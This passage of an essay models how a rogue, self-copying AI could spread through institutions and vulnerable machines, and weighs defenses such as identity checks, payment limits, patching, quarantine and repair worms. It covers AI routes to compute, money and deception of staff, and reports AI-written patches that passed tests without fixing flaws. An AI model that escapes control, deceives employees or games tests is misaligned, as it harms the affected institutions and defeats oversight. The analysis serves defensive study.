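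A company's decision to run an AI agent is different again, because managers may first want to see the agent at work elsewhere. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes simple contagions, which can spread from a single source, from complex ones, which require two or more sources. Meeting one infected person ten times can be as dangerous as meeting ten infected people once each, but hearing a strange story ten times from the same friend doesn't confirm it.

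Centola and Macy give four reasons why people wait for several sources:

- An innovation may become cheaper or more useful as others adopt it.
- It becomes more credible. Doctors, for example, hesitated to adopt new treatments until they saw colleagues using them.
- It becomes more legitimate, so that adopters no longer risk being shunned.
- Emotions grow stronger in a crowd.

The first three could apply to a company considering an unfamiliar AI agent. Individuals might need less reassurance. Some might run a copy because it paid them, or because they liked the idea of a free-roaming AI.

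Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, assumed that each member of a network adopts a behavior once a certain fraction of its contacts have done so. If that fraction is 20 percent, an institution with up to five contacts will adopt the behavior after one of them does, while an institution with 200 contacts will adopt it only after 40 of them do.

Well-connected institutions are therefore hard to tip, which reverses the usual role of hubs early in an outbreak. In the network used earlier to discuss hub immunization, now with institutions as the hosts, 99 percent have 4 links and 1 percent have 200. An infection that crossed every link would have an R of 69, almost all of it due to the hubs. With a threshold of 20 percent, a single adopter can't tip a hub. Watts's condition for a large cascade then omits the hubs from the sum for R, as if defenders had hardened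 them all, and R is 2.0. At a threshold of 30 percent, one adopter among four contacts can't tip a small institution either, so a single adopter can't start a cascade.

Extra links can have the same effect. Suppose each institution adopts a behavior once 20 percent of its contacts have. If every institution had 4 links, one adopter would be a quarter of each neighbor's contacts and could start a large cascade. With 6 links, it would be only a sixth, and the behavior wouldn't spread. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* notes that more links make it easier for an infection to spread widely but harder for a behavior with a given threshold. In very sparse networks, more links help both spread, because without them there is no path to most hosts. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) describes how added links first make large cascades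 possible and eventually suppress them.

These results depend on the threshold being a fraction of an institution's contacts. If every institution instead needed two adopters among its contacts, a hub would adopt more readily than a small institution because it has more contacts. A fraction seems more realistic for a large bank with hundreds of partners, but it is an assumption. In the simulations in *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026), the typical firm switched to digital technology after seeing about 9 successful adopters if it had 20 links and 25 if it had 50, which is close to half of its contacts in both cases. However, the simulated firms followed a rule that the researchers chose, so this isn't evidence about real companies.

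Adoption thresholds protect institutions well while adopters are rare, but poorly once they are common. The table compares two ways an institution with 50 contacts might adopt an AI. In the first, each contact that has adopted it has an independent 2 percent chance of passing it on to the institution. In the second, the institution adopts the AI once 10 of its contacts have.

| Share of all institutions that have adopted | Chance of adoption, single-contact spread | Chance of adoption, threshold of 10 contacts |
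|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | Practically none |
| 5% | 5% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 15% | 14% | 21% |
| 25% | 22% | 84% |

Slow early adoption would be a poor guide to later spread. R would be close to zero at first, but adoption could spread rapidly if 15 percent of institutions adopted the AI at once, perhaps through a popular product. As with copies that work better in large groups, a large outbreak could succeed even if small ones had failed. Watts found that large cascades are rare in highly connected networks but tend to reach much of the network when they happen, so a long quiet period is weak evidence of safety.

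Differences between institutions also matter. Watts found that a network is more vulnerable if thresholds vary, because a few hosts with low thresholds can set off the others. Variation in the number of links per host makes the network less vulnerable, although it helps infections spread.

Spread between two groups of institutions also depends on the number of ties between them, which Centola and Macy call the width of the bridge. One traveler can carry a disease from one city to another, but a complex contagion that requires two sources can't cross a single tie, because nobody on the far side has contact with two adopters. An AI product that spread by example might therefore stay within one industry or country for a long time, even if some companies had partners elsewhere.

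Simple contagion, such as infection, and complex contagion, which depends on thresholds, are the two ends of a spectrum. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) places its model of harmful behavior spreading through institutions at the threshold end. For a rogue AI, the position on the spectrum probably depends on the route. Deception is close to the infection end, and voluntary adoption is close to the threshold end. A next-generation matrix can describe spread by deception, but it has no fixed entry for voluntary adoption, because the effect of one more adopter depends on how many there already are.

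### Hardening an institution

An institution can harden itself by adopting procedures that make it less likely to supply an AI with computers, money or access. Cloud firms, for example, can check who their customers are. If each firm's check catches 95 percent of false identities and an AI applies to 20 firms, the chance that at least one accepts it is 64 percent, assuming the checks are independent. Firms could make repeated attempts less useful by sharing details of rejected applicants.

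An AI could also go straight to a firm that doesn't check. If nine of every ten cloud firms had perfect checks, R_o might hardly fall, as long as the rest had enough servers to rent. Coverage should therefore be measured by the share of computing power that an AI can't obtain, not the share of firms with good procedures.

Payment controls can work even after an AI has opened an account. A spending limit reduces the number of machines an AI can rent with one stolen or fraudulent account. In the example with two kinds of host, reducing this number from 2 to 1 would bring R below 1. Rented servers also need regular payment, so a bank that blocks the money ends the infectious period of every copy that depends on those payments. Cryptocurrency would make payments harder to block, because an AI could move to a new token faster than anyone could shut down the old one.

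Staff procedures protect against deception. If an AI can fool one employee 10 percent of the time, requiring two people to approve each new account or large payment lowers its chance of success to 1 percent, provided they judge independently. If the second person trusts the first's judgment, the chance stays near 10 percent.

A company can also require confirmation from a second source before it acts on a request. This turns a simple contagion into a complex one, since repeated messages from the same sender no longer help the attacker. But a rogue AI with many copies could pose as a supplier, the supplier's bank and a manager at the same time. Employees can make this much harder by calling a phone number the company already had on file instead of one that came with the request.

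## How much coverage can be reached

Stopping a self-copying program can require hardening anywhere from half to more than 99 percent of the vulnerable machines. No public data show what share of machines is immune to attack. The closest figures measure how many known flaws organizations repair and how long the repairs take.

### What organizations repair

CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* adds that the data cover more than 13,000 organizations, and that the median number of listed flaws an organization had to patch rose from 11 to 16.

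The 26 percent counts only flaws that were fully fixed, and one neglected machine is enough to keep a flaw out of that count, so the figure doesn't measure coverage. Suppose an organization has 26 machines with the same flaw, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of being repaired. The organization would fix all 26 only about 26 percent of the time, even though coverage would average 95 percent.

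The security firm Qualys, which supplied repair data to Verizon, counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35 percent of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 percent in 2024. About 9 percent had no prospect of near-term repair.

If an attacker could use only one flaw, coverage would therefore be 65 percent after four weeks and might eventually reach 91 percent. The table shows what happens if every machine starts with several flaws the attacker can use and owners repair each flaw independently.

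| Usable flaws per machine | Fully repaired after 28 days | Highest R0 this could stop | Fully repaired in the long run | Highest R0 this could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 2.9 | 91% | 11 |
| 3 | 27% | 1.4 | 75% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.0 | 39% | 1.6 |

The real numbers are probably better than those in the lower rows, since careful owners tend to repair everything. But organizations that pay for Qualys's scans may be more careful than average. Qualys also sells tools for faster patching, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious.

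The table helps explain a disagreement about the AI worm that Guan and colleagues built. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology argued that such a worm finds another hole whenever someone patches one. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University replied that prompt patching, strong passwords and a second login step still help. Both are partly right, because each patch removes one way in, but a machine is immune only when the worm has no way in left.

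Many breaches don't begin with a software flaw. Of those Verizon studied, 31 percent began with an exploited flaw, 16 percent with phishing and 13 percent with stolen or misused credentials. Organizations are also slow to fix weak logins. Resolving half of the weak passwords and faulty permission settings in outside suppliers' cloud accounts took almost eight months.

Repair work has grown faster than the capacity to do it. Cases in the Qualys data rose from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Organizations closed more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year, and the median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days, but the share still open after four weeks increased.

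### The attackers' head start

Coverage matters most when an attack begins, but few machines have the patch by then. Abbasi reports that organizations had repaired only 12 percent of cases before CISA listed the flaw. Coverage of 12 percent would stop an infection only if its R0 were below about 1.14.

Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities vary greatly. The security firm Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation in the third quarter of 2026, with 71 percent of exploitation starting within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a median of 80 days for the first half of the year, down from 120 days in 2025.

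The two firms counted different flaws. Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity. VulnCheck, a firm that collects evidence of attacks, counted all 495 flaws it added to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities, including old ones. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) breaks them down by age:

| Time from publication to first known attack | Share of the 495 flaws |
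|---|---|
| Less than a day, or attacked before publication | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 15% |
| 32 days to a year | 32% |
| 1 to 4 years | 19% |
| More than 4 years | 11% |

Most owners in the first group had little or no chance to install a patch in time, while those in the last group had years. A fast patching program helps with the groups in between, where a delay of 43 days means that some machines are patched in time and others are still exposed.

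Repair times depend just as much on which flaws are counted. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports that the rating agency Moody's found a median repair time of 87 days for flaws known to be exploited and 107 days for others. Moody's data cover flaws disclosed over the two years to February 2026, so they are older than the third-quarter attack figures.

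CISA's official list also misses many attacks. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, a medical records program. In November 2026, attackers went after new flaws in OpenEMR within 24 hours of the flaws receiving their official numbers. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks on VulnCheck's decoy servers over the next 23 days. None of the flaws was on CISA's list at the time, so a clinic that patched only listed flaws would have stayed exposed.

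### Devices that no longer get updates

If a share x of vulnerable machines can never be patched, patching the rest can't by itself bring R below R0 × x. With an R0 of 50 and 5 percent of machines unpatchable, R would still be 2.5 after owners had patched all the others.

Nobody knows how much coverage can actually be reached. Madhavapeddy (2026) writes in *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat* that owners can't easily upgrade hundreds of millions of embedded devices. Embedded devices are computers built into other products, such as routers, cameras and medical equipment.

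The most important unsupported devices are at the edge of a network, where they connect it to the internet. A government fact sheet published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime center, warns that state-backed attackers use unsupported firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways to enter networks and stay there. These devices can be hubs because much of an organization's traffic passes through them.

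Owners can still replace an unrepairable device, disconnect it or put a supported firewall in front of it. In February 2026 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to replace theirs. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, agencies have three months to find the devices on CISA's list and a year to replace those that had already lost support. The order doesn't bind companies or households, which own most such devices.

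### Why voluntary coverage stops short

Even when a patch exists, an owner may have little reason to install it. Chris Bauch and David Earn analyzed the same problem for vaccines in *Vaccination and the Theory of Games* (2004), assuming that people compare only their own risks. Let r be the risk of harm from the vaccine divided by the risk of harm from the disease, and let π be the chance that an unvaccinated person eventually catches it. Vaccination is then worthwhile only if r is smaller than π.

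As coverage rises, π falls, until it equals r and nobody gains by changing their decision. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. To find it, Bauch and Earn considered a disease that circulates permanently while births replace deaths. A share v of newborns is vaccinated, and the susceptible share of the population stays at 1/R0. An unvaccinated person then escapes infection for life with probability 1/(R0 × (1 − v)), so

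π = 1 − 1/(R0 × (1 − v))

Setting π equal to r gives the voluntary coverage:

v = 1 − 1/(R0 × (1 − r))

| Cost of protection relative to infection (r) | Coverage if R0 = 5 | Coverage if R0 = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the herd immunity threshold) | 80% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 96% |
| 0.9 | None | 80% |

In this model, voluntary coverage stays below the threshold whenever protection has any drawback, which means self-interest alone can't eradicate a disease. The risk of infection is zero at the threshold, so even a tiny drawback is enough to deter the next person.

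For a computer, r is the cost of protecting it divided by the loss its owner would suffer from an infection. A bank may lose millions, which makes r very small. The owner of a hijacked television box may not notice anything, since the box keeps playing films while it attacks other people's machines. If updating the box is more trouble for its owner than the infection, r is above 1 and no owner in that position updates.

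The model assumes that people know their risks and care only about themselves. Many parents vaccinate out of habit, because a school requires it, or to protect others. Computer owners often don't know that a machine is vulnerable, or even that they own it. Real coverage can therefore be above or below the equilibrium, but people still have an incentive to rely on others' protection.

*Interdependent Security* (2003), by Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal, models a firm that can protect itself against direct attacks but not against threats that arrive through a partner. Its main example is an airline that screens its own bags but accepts transferred bags from other airlines.

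Suppose that two firms are connected and that an attack would cost either of them L = $1 million. An unprotected firm suffers a direct attack with probability p = 10 percent, and an unprotected partner passes one on with probability q = 20 percent. Protection costs c. If the partner is protected, protection is worth buying when

c < p × L = $100,000

If the partner is unprotected, it is worth buying only when

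c < p × (1 − q) × L = $80,000

The value falls because the firm can avoid a direct attack and still suffer the same loss through its partner. Kunreuther and Heal assume that a second attack does no further damage. If protection costs $90,000, there are two equilibria. Either both firms buy protection and pay $90,000 each, or neither does and each has an expected loss of $280,000. A firm that bought protection alone would pay $90,000 and still face an expected loss of $200,000 through its partner, so it is better off doing nothing.

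With ten connected firms, the first to protect itself would gain only 0.1 × 0.8⁹ × $1 million, or about $13,000. But each firm that does so makes protection more valuable to the others, so paying a few to start could lead the rest to follow.

When others are protected, people have less reason to protect themselves in the vaccination game but more reason in interdependent security. The vaccination game fits a patch that blocks an infection whatever its source, while interdependent security fits a company whose suppliers can log in to its systems. The supplier situation is common, as outside firms played a part in 48 percent of the breaches in Verizon's latest data.

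### Updates and legal standards

The vaccination game suggests raising coverage by making protection easier for owners or making infection worse for them. Automatic updates make protection easier. Nappa and colleagues studied patching on 8.4 million computers over five years in *The Attack of the Clones* (2015) and found that programs that updated themselves had significantly shorter median times to patch. In their data too, few vulnerable computers had the patch when an attack appeared, with a median share of at most 14 percent.

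The main objection to automatic updates is that they create a hub. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and an attacker who controlled an update channel like that could do far worse. Vendors can limit the damage by sending each update to a small share of machines first. If attackers take three days on average to attack, a trial of several hours reduces protection only slightly, though it would be too slow against a worm like Slammer.

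Automatic updates also work only while the manufacturer keeps writing them. Since April 2024, British law has banned the sale of consumer devices with a shared default password and has required makers to state how long they will provide security updates. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will normally require makers to support new products with security updates for at least five years.

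The British password rule blocks the method that Mirai used, but both laws apply mainly to new products. If owners replaced a tenth of their remaining old devices each year, 59 percent would still be in use after five years and 12 percent after 20. A national law also does not cover devices in other countries, which can attack across borders.

Governments can set deadlines for their own agencies more quickly. Garrity describes 2026 CISA guidance that calls for patching in as little as three days when, for example, attackers are already using a flaw or can automate the attack. The three-day deadline matches Rapid7's average, but most organizations are far from meeting it, since Verizon's median is 43 days.

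### Quarantine and court orders

An internet provider can make an infection harder for customers to ignore by cutting off most of their internet access. Çetin and colleagues tested this in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), with 220 customers of one provider whose devices were infected with Mirai. The provider put some of them in a "walled garden", where they could reach only a few websites until they had dealt with the infection. Within 14 days, 92 percent of those infections were gone.

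Emailing customers had no visible effect compared with sending no notice. Among customers who received no notice, 58 to 74 percent of infections disappeared anyway, perhaps because owners restarted or unplugged their devices. Only 5 percent of the customers who had cleaned their devices were infected again in the next five months. The researchers couldn't explain the low rate, since Mirai reinfected devices in their laboratory within minutes.

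The quarantine itself matters more to the spread of an infection than the 92 percent, because it ends a device's infectious period even if the owner takes two weeks to clean it. A provider that isolated infected customers within a day could greatly reduce R.

Internet providers first have to notice the infection, which would be much harder with an AI that made only a few well-chosen login attempts a day than with Mirai. Wrongly cutting off a household can disable its phone or medical alarm. Providers also have little commercial reason to pay for cleanup.

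Courts can authorize the police to remove malware directly. In 2021 a US court let the FBI delete hidden access programs that attackers had left on hundreds of Microsoft Exchange mail servers. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted the PlugX malware from about 4,258 American computers and networks by sending the malware its own self-delete command.

These operations reached owners who had done nothing, but they removed infections without making the machines immune. The 2021 operation didn't patch the servers. In an operation against the KV botnet, made public in January 2024, the FBI removed malware from office and home routers that mostly no longer received updates. It also blocked the routers from contacting the botnet, but restarting a router removed the block and made the router vulnerable again.

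Court orders are also slow to obtain, and they don't cover machines in other countries. Investigators must find the infected machines, test the removal command and persuade a judge that the command won't do damage. That can be fast enough to stop a botnet that lasts for years, but an AI that doubled every few days could grow a thousandfold in a month.

### AI that finds and repairs flaws

AI has greatly increased the number of known security flaws. VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new ones in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, and said researchers had found most of them with AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*).

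Repairs have not kept up. Anthropic runs Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its strongest models, and publishes a ledger of the flaws found in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reviewed the ledger as it stood on November 2. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the count for each stage:

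| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Total findings | 37,966 |
| Listed individually in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| – Duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| – Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| – Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| – Marked fixed | 217 |

Only about 4 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers were marked fixed. In the two months before the review, the total number of findings rose by almost 12,000, and the number of fixes rose by 15.

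However, the ledger undercounts repairs. VulnCheck itself found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

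Checking candidate flaws takes longer than finding them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The company now also lets maintainers run scans and check the results themselves. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

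Marking a flaw as fixed in the ledger doesn't add to coverage until owners install the new version. If owners can install only so many patches a month, releasing many more may lower the share of machines that have any given patch.

So far, attackers haven't used most of the new flaws. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws grew by 45 percent, but the number of newly exploited ones grew by only 10 percent. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for flaws in general. These figures are reassuring about today's criminals, who need only a few good methods, but they are weaker evidence about an AI that could write an exploit for each flaw it came across.

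AI could also write the patches. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws under varying conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often blocked one route of attack but left another open, or added checks that passed the tests without fixing the cause.

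Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and more capable models may do better. But a partial repair is worse than it looks, because the owner assumes the machine is protected and it is counted that way in the statistics. Against an attacker who tries variations on the old exploit, protection that seemed all-or-nothing would be leaky.

### An immune system for the internet

These measures do little for an old device whose owner ignores it. Madhavapeddy proposes to repair such devices without waiting for the owner. Defensive programs on each local network would learn of a new flaw and use AI to write a harmless exploit for it. They would then break into nearby vulnerable devices and fix the flaw within seconds. Madhavapeddy calls these "antibotty networks", after antibodies and botnets. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, similarly suggests that people may need to release AI agents onto the internet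 as a kind of white blood cell.

Programmers have already tried crude forms of self-spreading protection. In August 2003 the worm Welchia entered Windows computers through the same flaw as the Blaster worm, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Its traffic also disrupted large networks, including the US Navy's. Hajime, a worm discovered in 2016, blocked several of the ports that the Mirai malware used, but the protection lasted only until the device restarted.

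A repair tool that copies itself without permission is a worm, even if it is meant to help. It can crash devices, and it is hard to recall if it contains a mistake. Crashing a camera is a nuisance, but crashing a pacemaker could kill its user. An attacker could also capture the tool and replace the repair with something harmful, or disguise a malicious worm as a repair.

A repair worm would usually arrive too late as well. Suppose a harmful worm and a repair worm spread at the same rate among the same vulnerable machines, and neither can remove the other. The ratio of machines they hold stays constant. If the harmful worm has 1,000 machines when the repair worm starts from one, the repair worm will reach only about one vulnerable machine in 1,000. If the repair worm starts from 10,000 machines instead, it will protect about 91 percent of those still uninfected.

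The advantage comes from having defenders in place beforehand, and they don't need to copy themselves. A fixed program on each home router could repair only the devices behind it, which would avoid runaway spread. However, the exploits it uses could still break devices, or attackers could obtain them.

Legal permission would remain a problem. Madhavapeddy quotes a colleague, Justin Cormack, who knew the maintainer of a program whose flaw remained unpatched on millions of devices. The maintainer wanted to repair them and could have done so, but a lawyer advised that it would be illegal. Owners could give consent in advance, for example in their contract with an internet provider. If they had to opt in, the system would mostly protect people who already cared about security. If it were on by default, it could reach neglected devices too, but somebody would have to be liable for the devices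 it broke.
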